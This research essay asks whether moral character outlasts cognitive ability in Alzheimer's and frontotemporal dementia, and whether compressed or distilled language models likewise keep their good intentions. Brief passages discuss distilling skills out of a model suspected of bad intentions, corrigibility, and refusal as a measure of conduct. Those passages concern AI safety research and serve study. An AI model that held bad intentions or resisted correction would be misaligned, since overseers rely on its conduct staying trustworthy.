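# Does moral character outlast cognitive ability? Evidence from dementia and what it suggests about compressed AI models

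## What is the comparison between dementia and a compressed AI model, and what would it have to show?

Dementia is a group of symptoms, including loss of memory, language and reasoning, severe enough to interfere with daily life. Several diseases cause it, and they affect people differently. In Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause, memory usually fails early, but some families find that the person stays kind. In The Wall Street Journal's *Personal Identity In Our Morals, Not Our Memory*, a columnist describes a mother-in-law, Edith, who by the end had forgotten even her children's names but was still warm and sweet, so that to them "she was still Edith". Frontotemporal dementia can have the opposite effect, so that patients still know all their relatives' names but exploit them. For *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren,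 Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019) read the medical records of 220 Swedish patients. The records of those with frontotemporal dementia included blackmail of younger relatives to cover debts, and 13.4% of these patients had stolen, compared with 2.0% of those with Alzheimer's disease.

Developers routinely compress trained language models to make them smaller or reduce the computation they need, and the compressed model is often less able than the original. If a person with dementia can lose most of her memory and remain kind, perhaps a compressed model can lose much of its ability and keep the good intentions it acquired in training.

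Some plans for safe AI depend on whether a model's character survives compression. In iterated distillation and amplification, which the researcher Paul Christiano proposed, a person works with many copies of a trusted model to produce better answers than one copy could give. Developers then train a faster model to imitate those answers, and the cycle repeats with the new model. If each round lost a little of the intention to help, many rounds could lose most of it.

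Moral character here means a person's lasting tendencies to be honest, kind, fair and loyal, or the reverse. Good will is the narrower aim of doing right by others, not the ability to work out how. A grandmother who wants to comfort a crying child but cannot remember what comforts him has the aim without the ability. Capacity means memory, reasoning, language and planning in a person, and measured task performance in a model.

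### Two diseases and a way of describing personality

Alzheimer's disease accounts for an estimated 60% to 80% of dementia cases, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026). Early symptoms often include apathy, depression and trouble remembering recent conversations, names or events. The damage begins mainly in the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus and help form new memories, then spreads towards the back of the brain. The losses are uneven. According to research by Deborah Zaitchik, reported in WGBH's *Alzheimer's Challenges Notions of Memory and Identity* (2014), a patient may be wrong about whether zebras have stripes or whether a car is alive and still reason fairly well about social and moral matters.

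Frontotemporal dementia damages the frontal lobes and the front part of the temporal lobes. It is much rarer, and about 60% of patients are between 45 and 60. Its behavioural variant begins with changes in conduct, empathy and self-control. According to *Mapping the clinical correlates of brain hypoperfusion in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, a diagnosis requires at least three core features, such as disinhibition, apathy, loss of empathy or compulsive behaviour, with memory and spatial ability relatively spared. In *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk*, Karcher, Hamza and Jantzi (2024) describe a man in his mid-forties in Switzerland, with no criminal record, who threatened to go to the police unless a former business associate paid him several thousand francs. He later told psychiatric experts that he had known this was illegal and had put short-term profit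 first. He also had some memory problems, so even this case does not show a decline in conduct alone.

Few patients have either disease alone. The Alzheimer's Association cites an autopsy study of 447 older people with presumed Alzheimer's dementia. Only 3% had the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease alone, 82% had those changes plus those of at least one other dementia, and 15% had a different dementia. So when researchers group living patients by their symptoms, the brain damage in those groups probably overlaps.

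To tell whether a patient has changed, many researchers also use the five-factor model of personality, which scores people on neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress), extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Patients often misjudge their own condition, so a relative may fill in the questionnaire twice, describing the patient as he is now and as the relative remembers him before the illness. A daughter might rate her father as just as ready to forgive an insult as he used to be, but much less likely to finish a job he has started. Her ratings would show that his conscientiousness had fallen but his agreeableness had not. Agreeableness is the closest of the five traits to good will, but relatives may find a charming swindler agreeable, and an irritable person can be scrupulously fair.

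### Three ways to compress a language model

A language model is largely made up of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Pruning removes some of these weights, usually by setting them to zero. *Neural Networks Compression for Language Modeling* (2017) describes a simple version in which an engineer chooses a threshold, removes every weight whose size is below it, and retrains the rest. This works because most weights are close to zero and contribute little to the output. A newer method, Wanda, also uses the strength of the signal each weight acts on, so it may keep a small weight that acts on a strong signal and remove a larger one that acts on a weak signal.

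Quantization keeps all the weights but stores them less precisely. The 2017 paper gives the example of rounding each weight to the nearest of 256 evenly spaced values, which takes 8 bits per weight. Developers now often use fewer bits. At 4 bits, each stored weight can take only 16 values, and a model with seven billion weights occupies roughly 3.5 gigabytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits.

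Distillation trains a new "student" model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of an existing "teacher" model, which stays unchanged. For example, a company might have its largest model answer a million customer questions, train a small model on the answers, and then run the small one at a fraction of the cost. The student can learn from the teacher's outputs alone, without inheriting any of its weights.

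Some safety researchers hope to do the reverse of what the dementia comparison describes, by passing on a model's abilities without its bad disposition. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes starting with a capable model that developers suspect of bad intentions. They would select outputs that show its skills, filter out the bad conduct, and train a weaker but trustworthy model on the rest. Redwood rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising, and researchers disagree about how much of a model's intent passes to another model trained on its outputs.

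### The argument in four steps

As an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. In some people, good will outlasts capacity.
2. It does so because good will is simpler than capacity, or more deeply learned, or housed in a different part of the brain.
3. Compressing a model resembles cognitive decline.
4. A compressed model should therefore lose ability before it loses good intentions.

Different writers have defended parts of this argument, but the whole is best treated as something to test, with separate evidence for each step.

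Stories such as Edith's provide some initial evidence for the claim about people. Better studies would follow the same patients from before the illness, record what they did as well as how pleasant they seemed, and rely on observers with no stake in the answer. Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, reviewed 17 studies and concluded that patients with Alzheimer's disease typically keep an emotional aversion to harm. This conclusion covers only part of moral character, because most of the studies asked patients to judge dilemmas and stories, and the review excluded research that dealt only with cheating or dishonesty.

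If the kindness that families see were sometimes new, that would count against the claim. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Would You Rather Lose Your Morals or Your Memory?*, the psychologist Nina Strohminger recalls a woman who had not been very nice before she fell ill but became "really, really nice" as the disease progressed. A visitor who met her only then might have thought she was like Edith. Her gentleness was a change in her character, so it cannot show that character persists.

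The three explanations for why good will might outlast cognitive ability lead to different predictions. If good will is simple, even a small or damaged system should have room for it. If long practice has fixed it deeply, it should be among the last things lost under most kinds of damage. But if it merely depends on a different part of the brain, it survives Alzheimer's disease because of where that disease does its damage, and a disease that damages other areas could destroy it first. Frontotemporal dementia looks like such a disease, although patients may be losing self-control rather than good will. Mario Mendez of the University of California, Los Angeles, says in Alzforum's *When Frontotemporal Dementia Leads to Crime* that these patients tend to act on impulse, whereas sociopaths plan their crimes and manipulate others.

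Some direct evidence supports the comparison between compression and cognitive decline. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight language models in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, zeroing weights, silencing artificial neurons and removing whole layers. The other three were compression methods in practical use, two for pruning and one for quantization. On 16 short-answer tasks, abilities failed in nearly the same order whatever the damage. Within a model, the median correlation in failure order was 0.90 between different types of random damage and 0.875 between compression and random damage. Models lost rare facts before common ones, and lost the ability to produce an answer before the ability to pick it from a list.

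Both patterns also occur in semantic dementia, in which patients gradually lose their knowledge of words and things. Wang and Bagci say the resemblance is only in what is lost and in what order. They do not claim a shared mechanism, and they did not test conduct.

Even for ability, the order does not always hold. Under the quantization method, it held within each model but not across models, where the median correlation was only 0.095. On long tasks such as writing code, 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order, short of the three-quarters the researchers had set as their test. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026), which covers twelve public models, reports that compression changes capabilities unevenly and in no fixed order. The capabilities it measures include mathematics and code, so the two papers may conflict less than they appear to.

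The choice of disease is another difficulty. Semantic dementia is a type of frontotemporal dementia, and according to the study Alzforum covered, its patients, like others with frontotemporal dementia, have criminal behaviour in their records more often than patients with Alzheimer's disease do. Even if a model declines like a patient with semantic dementia, that is no particular reason to expect an outcome like Edith's.

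To test the prediction about compressed models, researchers would compress a model and measure whether its ability or its good conduct declines faster. They often use refusal, a model's declining of a harmful request, as a rough measure of conduct. But a badly damaged model may do no harm only because it can no longer carry out the request, in which case its harmlessness is not evidence of good intentions.

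Test scores can also mislead. On a test with four options, guessing alone earns 25%, so Wang and Bagci calculate the share of ability that a damaged model keeps as

(damaged accuracy − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance).

A model that falls from 85% to 55% on such a test has lost half its ability. On a test with open answers, where guessing scores nothing, the same fall is a loss of about 35%. One model's performance was also about eight times as fragile under random damage when it had to write its answer twice in an exact layout as when it only had to choose among candidates. Wang and Bagci recomputed 13 published rankings of which tasks are most fragile, and in nine of them the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed once the comparison was fair.

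A refusal can be a short stock phrase, while a mathematical solution is long and has to be exact, so refusals might outlast mathematics for reasons unrelated to good will. The prediction would have convincing support if, under several compression methods, models lost other abilities but could still do harm and continued to avoid it. Evidence against it would be conduct declining before ability or in step with it, or the order of decline changing with the compression method.

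### Separable, cheaper or sturdier

Someone making this argument can confuse three claims about good will. One is that good will and capacity are separable, meaning that damage can remove either and leave the other. The standard evidence is a double dissociation, in which one patient loses the first function and keeps the second, and another does the reverse. Edith and the man in Switzerland look roughly like such a pair. Separability alone does not predict which of the two a new kind of damage will remove.

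Another claim is that good will needs less capacity than ability does. A small model might recognise a cruel plan that it could never have devised. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) makes a similar case for AI systems, arguing that judging outcomes is probably easier than bringing them about, and that reward models, which score another model's outputs during training, are often much smaller than the models they score. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues the opposite, on the grounds that training favours simple solutions, and that this helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations more than it helps acting in line with human values. Both essays concern new situations rather than damage. Something that needs little capacity can still be easy to break. A four-digit door code, for example, takes almost no memory, but one wrong digit makes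 it useless.

The prediction about compressed models depends on good will being sturdier than cognitive ability, so that the same damage harms it less. Sturdiness can take extra resources. A hospital that keeps copies of its records in five buildings needs five times the storage, but a fire in one building doesn't destroy the only copy. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes, and disputes, Christiano's suggestion of one way in which an AI system's good will might be sturdy. He suggests that a corrigible system, one that helps its overseers to correct it, would prefer to build successors that share the overseers' preferences, even if it understood those preferences imperfectly, so small errors would tend to shrink. But a system needs some ability to notice and repair its errors, and compression may reduce that ability too.

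In Wang and Bagci's model of damage, the share of a skill that survives is approximately exp(−n × h), where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the skill. If good conduct had a fragility of 0.5 and mathematics a fragility of 2, damage of strength 0.7 would leave about 70% of the conduct and 25% of the mathematics, and no amount of damage would reverse their order. The two dementias do not fit this pattern. If memory fails before conduct in Alzheimer's disease and conduct fails before memory in frontotemporal dementia, no single pair of fragilities can describe both. Such a reversal would support separability but weaken the case that good will is sturdier under every kind of damage.

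## Do kindness and honesty survive Alzheimer's disease?

Most studies find that agreeableness, which includes kindness, declines in people with Alzheimer's disease, although relatives usually report that it declines less than conscientiousness. There is much less evidence about honesty, because the usual questionnaires measure it only as part of broader traits.

The largest recent synthesis, by Terracciano, Luchetti and colleagues (2025), combined 13 studies that tracked people's ratings of their own personality over time (6,895 participants) with 26 studies in which relatives or other informants gave before-and-after ratings of the patient (1,069 people). People's own ratings changed by at most 0.2 standard deviations before dementia and by 0.3 to 0.5 once they had it. Informants reported much larger changes in dementia. In their ratings, neuroticism rose by more than 1 standard deviation,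 and extraversion and conscientiousness fell by more than 1. Agreeableness did not change as much.

Standard deviations show how far a change moves someone relative to other people. If scores follow a bell curve, a woman of average agreeableness scores higher than 50 people in every 100. If her score falls by 1 standard deviation while theirs stay the same, she scores higher than 16 of them. If it falls by 0.4 standard deviations, she scores higher than 34, and if it falls by 2, she scores higher than about two.

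Earlier reviews of informant ratings also found large changes in conscientiousness, but their estimates differed. *Personality changes in Alzheimer's disease* (Robins Wahlin and Byrne, 2011) found that it fell by 2 to 3 standard deviations, enough to take an average person into the bottom 2 or 3%. Agreeableness also fell consistently, but conscientiousness and neuroticism changed most. *Personality Changes With Dementia From the Informant Perspective* (Islam, Mazumder and colleagues, 2019) combined 18 samples with a total of 542 patients and found changes of more than 1 standard deviation in conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. More recent studies found smaller changes, as did studies of mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking that is greater than normal for the person's age but does not disrupt daily life. Doctors may now be diagnosing dementia earlier, so the newer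 samples may include people who were less ill.

### Patients and relatives report different declines

The informant studies suggest that kindness at least lasts better than self-discipline, but a very large study of people's own ratings found no such difference. *Changes in Personality Before and During Cognitive Impairment* (2023) analysed 50,786 assessments from 22,611 participants in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older people in the United States. Participants rated their own personality every four years between 2006 and 2020, and 5,507 of them had cognitive impairment. During impairment, agreeableness (b = −0.35) and conscientiousness (b = −0.34) fell fastest. Openness (−0.15) and extraversion (−0.14) fell less than half as fast, and neuroticism rose (0.10).

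Here b is the rate of change beyond the effects of ordinary ageing. Sutin, Luchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Purpose in Life Before and After Onset of Cognitive Impairment*, applied the same statistical approach to the same survey and measured change in standard deviations per decade. On that scale, agreeableness fell by about a third of a standard deviation over ten years of impairment. A steady decline at that rate would total 0.14 standard deviations over four years, moving an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 44th, a change many families would not notice.

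Sutin and colleagues counted participants as impaired if they scored 11 or lower out of 27 on a telephone test in which they recalled words, repeatedly subtracted seven and counted backwards. The survey did not diagnose Alzheimer's disease. Most of the impaired participants probably had only mild impairment, since they could still take part and describe themselves. The people who had changed most may have dropped out.

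Two other studies allow a closer comparison between patients and relatives. *Meta-Analysis of Personality Traits in Alzheimer's Disease* (D'Iorio, Garramone and colleagues, 2018) pooled ten studies that compared 603 people with Alzheimer's disease and 679 healthy people. In *Changes in personality traits in patients with Alzheimer's Disease* (2022), Lopes, Bahia and colleagues asked relatives of 30 patients in Brazil to describe the patient's personality at the time of the study and ten years earlier. The relatives were all spouses or children who had lived with the patient for at least 15 years. The table gives the results in standard deviations.

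| Source | Who gave the ratings | Comparison | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Changes in Personality Before and During Cognitive Impairment* | People with cognitive impairment | Change per decade | −0.35 | −0.34 |
| D’Iorio and colleagues | Patients | Patients against healthy people | −0.44 | −0.39 |
| D’Iorio and colleagues | Relatives and other informants | Patients against healthy people | −0.42 | −1.12 |
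| Lopes and colleagues | Relatives | Now against ten years earlier | −0.87 | −1.97 |

The comparisons differ between rows, so a bigger number in one row does not necessarily mean a bigger change. But conscientiousness and agreeableness fall by similar amounts when people rate themselves, and conscientiousness falls more than twice as far as agreeableness when relatives rate them.

In D'Iorio and colleagues' analysis, patients and informants nearly agreed about how much patients differ from healthy people in agreeableness. The difference was 0.44 in patients' own ratings, slightly larger than in informants' ratings. The estimate from patients was less certain because it came from only four studies, whose results varied widely. Since it was not statistically significant, D'Iorio and colleagues treat patients' self-rated agreeableness as similar to that of healthy people. Patients and informants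 disagreed more about conscientiousness, where informants reported a gap nearly three times as large as patients did.

A man with Alzheimer's disease may forget that he left the gas bill unpaid and describe himself as reliable, while his wife knows about the bill because she finds the reminder. He is more likely to know that he has been snapping at her, at least in the early stages. If this pattern is typical, relatives judge conscientiousness better than patients do, and agreeableness really does decline less than conscientiousness, though it still declines.

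### How far to trust the ratings

Some patients have anosognosia, a lack of awareness of their own impairment, and may go on describing themselves as they used to be. The researchers who analysed the Health and Retirement Study argue that most patients recognise early changes in themselves. In PALTC's *Personality Changes Before Cognitive Impairment Aren’t Predictive of Dementia* (2023), a press release from the medical society that publishes their journal, they note that patients' ratings of themselves shifted in the same direction as those of relatives and clinicians. That is evidence of some awareness, but patients could still be underestimating how much they have changed.

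Relatives have to recall what someone was like years ago, knowing what has happened since. A husband who misses his wife's warmth may remember her as kinder than she was, which would exaggerate how much she has changed. Lopes and colleagues had no comparison group of healthy people, so they could not separate the effects of the disease from those of ordinary ageing or idealised memories. According to *Interaction between personality traits and cerebrospinal fluid biomarkers of Alzheimer’s disease pathology*, cognitive decline can also affect ratings by changing the relationship between carer and patient.

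Carers are often exhausted, and Rhodes, Mechanic-Hamilton and colleagues (2023) list this burden and patients' reduced insight as obstacles to accurate ratings. A daughter whose father wakes her four times a night may find it hard to call him considerate, even if he doesn't know he is doing it. In *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status*, Tolea and Galvin (2020) studied 79 pairs of patients and carers. The carers rated patients lower on agreeableness than the patients rated themselves, and agreement between the two was only moderate, at 0.49 where 1 is perfect.

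But carers may be exhausted because the patient really has changed. In *Emotion Detection Deficits and Decreased Empathy in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease*, Martinez, Multani and colleagues (2018) link patients' reduced empathy to their carers' mood and burden. Adjusting the ratings for burden might therefore remove some of the decline that researchers are trying to measure.

Better evidence would come from relatives who rated the person before the illness began and at intervals afterwards. Islam and colleagues call for repeated ratings of this kind from both patients and informants.

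### Scales that mix ability with character

Conscientiousness, even when rated accurately, is a poor measure of good will. Many of these studies use the NEO Personality Inventory. *The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer's disease* (Bednorz and Religa, 2026) lists the inventory's six facets of conscientiousness as competence, order, dutifulness, achievement striving, self-discipline and deliberation. Islam and colleagues found that competence and self-discipline fell most. A woman who can no longer cook a meal without losing track of the steps has become less competent, but she may be just as decent as before.

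Dutifulness sounds more like a moral quality, but someone who forgets a promise can score as low on it as someone who deliberately breaks one. Much of the 2 to 3 standard deviation fall that Robins Wahlin and Byrne reported could therefore be a loss of capacity that the questionnaire records as a change in personality.

Agreeableness has a similar problem, though probably a smaller one. Its facets are trust, straightforwardness, altruism, compliance, modesty and tender-mindedness. If a patient puts her purse in the oven, forgets, and accuses the cleaner of taking it, her relatives may rate her as less trusting, even though her memory has failed and her suspicion is understandable given what she remembers.

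Lopes and colleagues used a Brazilian questionnaire that scores kindness separately, and their result is the most direct evidence here that kindness declines in Alzheimer's disease. On a seven-point scale, relatives rated patients' current kindness at 4.20 and their kindness ten years earlier at 5.77, a fall of 1.06 standard deviations. The other parts of agreeableness fell less. Pro-sociability fell by 0.56 and trust in people by 0.27, and the drop in trust was small enough to be due to chance. Competence fell about twice as far as kindness, by 2.15. The study had only 30 patients, so all of these figures are rough.

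Some of the apparent loss of kindness may be a loss of motivation. An apathetic patient who used to phone a sick friend every Sunday may stop because he no longer initiates activities, even if he still cares about the friend. Sutin and colleagues found that in one American survey, participants' sense of purpose in life fell by 0.35 standard deviations per decade of impairment, the same rate as agreeableness. In a second American survey, sense of purpose fell by 0.44 standard deviations per decade. We would expect equal rates if a general loss of motivation were lowering several scores together, but equal rates do not prove a common cause.

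None of these studies clearly shows whether honesty survives. The nearest facet of agreeableness is straightforwardness, but the overall agreeableness figures combine it with five others. Memory loss also makes honesty hard for others to judge. A patient who insists he has taken his tablets when they are still in the box is probably not lying. Liljegren and colleagues found few thefts by patients with Alzheimer's disease, which is mildly reassuring, but people can lie without stealing.

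In their 2025 synthesis, Terracciano and colleagues were surprised to find that personality, as measured by trait questionnaires, changed slightly less in frontotemporal dementia than in Alzheimer's disease, even though frontotemporal dementia is the one known for callous and antisocial conduct. Either the two diseases differ less than clinical descriptions suggest, or the five traits on these questionnaires leave out much of what families mean when they say that someone has lost his decency. The second explanation seems more likely, and if it is right, the questionnaires could also miss decency that survives in Alzheimer's disease.

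### Catching a feeling and caring about a person

Research on empathy comes closer to good will because it deals with how people respond to one another's feelings. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling something in response. If a man can no longer tell why his wife is crying but her tears still upset him, he has lost some cognitive empathy and kept some affective empathy.

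Alzheimer's disease seems to damage mainly cognitive empathy. *Differences and Similarities in Empathy Deficit and Its Neural Basis* describes this as the consensus, although individual studies have been inconclusive. In *Social cognition in mild cognitive impairment and dementia*, Shi, Chapman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 studies with 2,409 participants. People with Alzheimer's dementia were worse than people with mild cognitive impairment at recognising emotions and at inferring what others think or intend, but their empathy appeared intact.

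Only five of the 28 studies measured empathy, and they compared patients with people who already had some impairment, so they cannot rule out an earlier loss. Shi and colleagues cite previous meta-analyses that compared patients with healthy older adults, and affective empathy appeared to survive in those analyses too. By contrast, *Affective Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* (Carr and Mendez, 2018) found a large deficit in patients with behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia. Their empathic concern, meaning their sympathy for people in difficulty, was 1.12 standard deviations below that of healthy people.

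Emotional contagion, such as when one baby's crying sets off another's, even grows stronger in Alzheimer's disease. *Self-awareness in Dementia* defines it as the automatic echoing of other people's emotional states. Sturm and colleagues (2013), in *Heightened emotional contagion in mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer’s disease*, measured it in 111 healthy people, 62 with mild cognitive impairment and 64 with Alzheimer's disease. It was higher in people with mild impairment than in healthy people, and highest in those with Alzheimer's disease. Brain scans showed that people with more contagion had less tissue in parts of the temporal lobes, mainly on the right, that help detect emotional signals and restrain emotional reactions. Depression was also more common among the patients, but National Geographic reported that only contagion was linked to the loss of brain tissue, so contagion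 is unlikely to be just a side effect of low mood.

A person can catch someone's feeling without caring about them. Sturm and colleagues measured contagion with a scale of personal distress, from a questionnaire that has a separate scale for empathic concern. A patient who cries when a visitor cries may want to comfort the visitor, or may want the visitor to leave so that the unpleasant feeling stops. People can also care without catching the feeling, as when a good nurse stays calm while she helps. Choi and Jeong (2017), in *Elevated emotional contagion in a mouse model of Alzheimer's disease*, found that mice with a version of the disease froze more than ordinary mice when they watched another mouse suffer. The freezing shows that they picked up the other mouse's fear, but it did not help that mouse.

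The brain scans are also relevant to whether this warmth survived the disease or came from it. If emotional contagion rises because a damaged temporal lobe no longer restrains emotional reactions, the disease produced the warmth, and patients who were cold all their lives might show it too. The woman Nina Strohminger remembers becoming nicer as she declined could be such a case, though nobody measured her emotional contagion. Medical Xpress (2013) also reports the researchers' suggestion that patients may copy other people's emotions as they become less able to gauge their own, and that this may help them cope and hide their condition.

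A mother who returns every smile will seem warm to cheerful visitors. A better test of whether she cares would be what she does when a visitor is in pain and comforting him takes effort. Contagion might make her more likely to comfort him, since someone who never registers distress has no reason to respond to it, but a high contagion score does not show that she would.

### Which patients change, and when

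The personalities of people who will develop Alzheimer's disease seem to change very little in the years before symptoms appear. *Personality Change in the Preclinical Phase of Alzheimer Disease* (Terracciano, An and colleagues, 2017) followed 2,046 older adults in the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging for up to 36 years, and 194 of them developed the disease. Before it began, their agreeableness changed at almost the same rate as that of people who stayed well, with a difference of 0.01 points a year on a scale where one standard deviation is 10 points. Their conscientiousness also did not fall between their last two assessments, which took place on average about 6.5 and 3.5 years before dementia began.

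The future patients scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on conscientiousness than people who stayed well, but the gap was not clearly widening. Part of the difference that D'Iorio and colleagues found between patients and healthy people may therefore have existed long before the illness. This is less likely for agreeableness, because the Baltimore groups did not differ significantly on it.

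In the Health and Retirement Study, agreeableness and conscientiousness did decline slightly before impairment, by 0.11 and 0.12 standard deviations per decade. Changes that small are easy to miss in a group of 194. Other results are mixed. For example, Bednorz and Religa cite a study in which neuroticism rose before diagnosis. But no one has shown a large loss of agreeableness at this stage.

Results are similar in mild cognitive impairment. *Differences regarding the five-factor personality model in patients with subjective cognitive decline* compared patients in Vienna who had only noticed a decline in themselves with patients who had mild cognitive impairment. The groups differed in empathy, but not significantly in agreeableness or conscientiousness.

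The changes are larger once dementia begins, but it is unclear whether agreeableness keeps falling as the disease advances. Lopes and colleagues found similar falls in agreeableness in 16 patients with mild dementia and 14 with moderate dementia, though a difference could go undetected in groups that small. They excluded patients with severe dementia, and the participants in the Health and Retirement Study were still well enough to describe themselves. Edith, who stayed warm after forgetting her children's names, was probably more ill than almost anyone in either study.

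Patients also differ a great deal. Kindness ratings fell by an average of 1.57 points, and Lopes and colleagues' statistics imply that the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If those changes followed a bell curve, relatives would have rated about one patient in six as at least as kind as ten years before. The same calculation gives about one in 25 for competence. Some of this variation must come from inconsistent ratings, so the true share of patients who stayed as kind could be smaller.

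A person's character before the illness also matters. D'Iorio and colleagues describe a theory that Alzheimer's disease shifts most patients in the same direction but largely preserves their order, so those who scored highest on a trait before the illness still score highest after it. The order probably does change somewhat, since the Baltimore researchers note that personality is less stable in people with cognitive impairment. But if the theory is roughly right, a family can be correct that their mother is still kind even though she is less kind than she was. Suppose she was once kinder than 93 people in 100. If her kindness fell by 0.42 standard deviations, the decline D'Iorio and colleagues give for agreeableness, she would still be kinder than 86 in 100. After the larger fall in kindness that Lopes and colleagues found, she would be kinder than 67 in 100.

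## What does frontotemporal dementia change, if patients can still say what is wrong?

Frontotemporal dementia changes what patients do much more than what they say is right. According to their medical records, these patients steal, make unwanted sexual advances and break traffic laws far more often than patients with Alzheimer's disease. Yet when researchers ask them which acts are wrong, they usually answer much as healthy people do. They also seem to have weaker feelings of the kind that normally stop people from harming others or move them to help, though the evidence for this is less solid than the evidence about conduct.

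### What patients do

Doctors diagnose the behavioural variant partly from a patient's bad conduct, so living patients with the diagnosis can be expected to behave badly. Liljegren and colleagues' Swedish cohort largely avoids this problem, because pathologists examined the brains of all 220 patients after death. Of the 119 patients with frontotemporal dementia, 42.0% did something criminal during their illness, compared with 14.9% of the 101 with Alzheimer's disease. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of criminal behaviour (the number of patients who offended divided by the number who did not) were 3.5 times as high in frontotemporal dementia. Among those who offended, 82% of patients with frontotemporal dementia did so more than once, compared with 53% of those with Alzheimer's disease.

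The researchers counted as "criminal" any act in the medical records that broke the law or could have had legal consequences, even if no court convicted the patient. They consulted a lawyer on difficult cases. Far fewer patients had contact with the police because of such an act (15.1% of those with frontotemporal dementia and 2.0% of those with Alzheimer's disease). The table shows the share of each group that committed each main type of offence. Some patients committed more than one type.

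| Type of offence | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic violations | 2.0% | 18.5% |
| Theft | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Sexual advances | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Mismanagement of money | 0% | 6.7% |
| Other, including threats, vandalism, fire-setting and stalking | 12.9% | 21.8% |

The diseases differed most in traffic violations, theft and sexual advances. The gap in the "other" category, which includes most of the offenders with Alzheimer's disease, was small enough to be due to chance.

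The same kind of trouble can also have different causes. Several patients with Alzheimer's disease got into financial difficulty because they forgot their monthly bills, while patients with frontotemporal dementia spent recklessly or bought run-down property and sold it at a large loss. *Delinquentes Verhalten im Rahmen frontotemporaler Demenzen und der Alzheimer-Erkrankung*, a German review by Haußmann, Krug and colleagues (2021), similarly attributes offences in frontotemporal dementia mainly to reduced empathy combined with disinhibition, and offences in Alzheimer's disease mainly to cognitive deficits. A woman who takes something from a shop because she forgot to pay has not become dishonest.

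The Swedish figures exclude physical aggression, which Liljegren and colleagues had covered in an earlier study and which is common in many dementias, often when carers are washing or dressing a patient. The 42.0% is therefore not a measure of violence. The reviewers also knew each patient's diagnosis as they read the records, so they may have judged ambiguous behaviour more harshly in frontotemporal dementia. Doctors who suspected the disease may have asked more questions about misconduct, although many of the notes came from nursing homes or from relatives who had contacted the clinic themselves. These biases could exaggerate the difference, but they are unlikely to explain a ninefold gap in traffic violations.

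*Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies of 236,360 people and found a similar gap. On average, 52.8% of patients with the behavioural variant had shown "criminal risk behavior", compared with 12.3% of patients with Alzheimer's disease. Most of the offences were minor. Only 339 of the people studied were in the behavioural-variant groups, while 94% had Alzheimer's disease. Some studies counted almost any misconduct, and others only drunk driving or physical aggression. When Schroeter and colleagues compared the two diseases only within studies that had assessed both in the same way, the odds of such behaviour were about eight times as high in the behavioural variant.

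Patients offend less as their illness advances. Schroeter and colleagues describe Finnish research that matched medical and police records. In the four years before diagnosis, people with either disease committed more crimes than the general population. After diagnosis, offending fell by up to half, and in most groups it was lower than in the general population.

These patients probably offended less as their brains deteriorated because they lost the ability to offend, not because they became more decent. Karcher and colleagues describe a Swiss blackmailer who, two years after his offences, needed help with most everyday tasks and could no longer use a computer, which he had used to send his threats. The psychiatrists judged that he was unlikely to reoffend, although his emotions were still blunted. A low rate of offending is therefore weak evidence of good will. This also applies to Alzheimer's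 disease, where some patients may steal nothing because they never go out alone.

### Giving and harming in the laboratory

Experiments can give every patient the same opportunity to be generous. Sturm, Perry and colleagues (2017) invented a "Giving Game" for *Prosocial deficits in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia relate to reward network atrophy*, and tried it with 20 patients with the behavioural variant, 15 with Alzheimer's disease and 39 healthy people. Each participant sat next to the experimenter and made 36 choices between two cards, which determined how much money the participant and the experimenter would each win. In nine rounds, participants could give the experimenter money at no cost to themselves. In another nine, giving reduced their own winnings. The other 18 rounds tested whether they understood the game.

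When giving was free, healthy people gave in 88% of rounds and patients with the behavioural variant in 70%. Patients with Alzheimer's disease gave in 76%, which did not differ significantly from either other group. With only 15 patients, the game does not show whether Alzheimer's disease spares or reduces this simple kind of generosity.

When giving had a cost, patients with the behavioural variant gave in 25% of rounds, patients with Alzheimer's disease in 31% and healthy people in 20%, but these differences were not significant. So patients with the behavioural variant were no greedier than the other two groups, although they were less likely to do a favour that cost them nothing.

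This makes it harder to blame all of their misconduct on poor self-control. A man who takes food from a stranger's plate may be failing to resist an impulse, but giving away money at no cost to oneself requires no such restraint, and participants could take as long as they liked to decide. The patients also believed that the experimenter would really be paid, and were more confident of it than the healthy participants were.

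Patients may have given less because they did not care, or because they did not pay attention to what the experimenter would win. In every round that checked understanding, one card was better for the participant, so someone who looked only at their own winnings would have passed those checks and then chosen at random in the rounds where giving was free. Relatives' ratings of participants' sympathy were also unrelated to how much participants gave in those rounds, which would be odd if the game measured compassion well.

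Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, tested willingness to cause harm. They studied 23 patients with the behavioural variant and 20 with Alzheimer's disease, whose scores on a general cognitive test were similar. In each round, patients chose between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer shocks. The money always went to the patient, but the shocks were sometimes for the patient and sometimes for another person. The researchers then estimated each patient's aversion to harm, κ, from the equation

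ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

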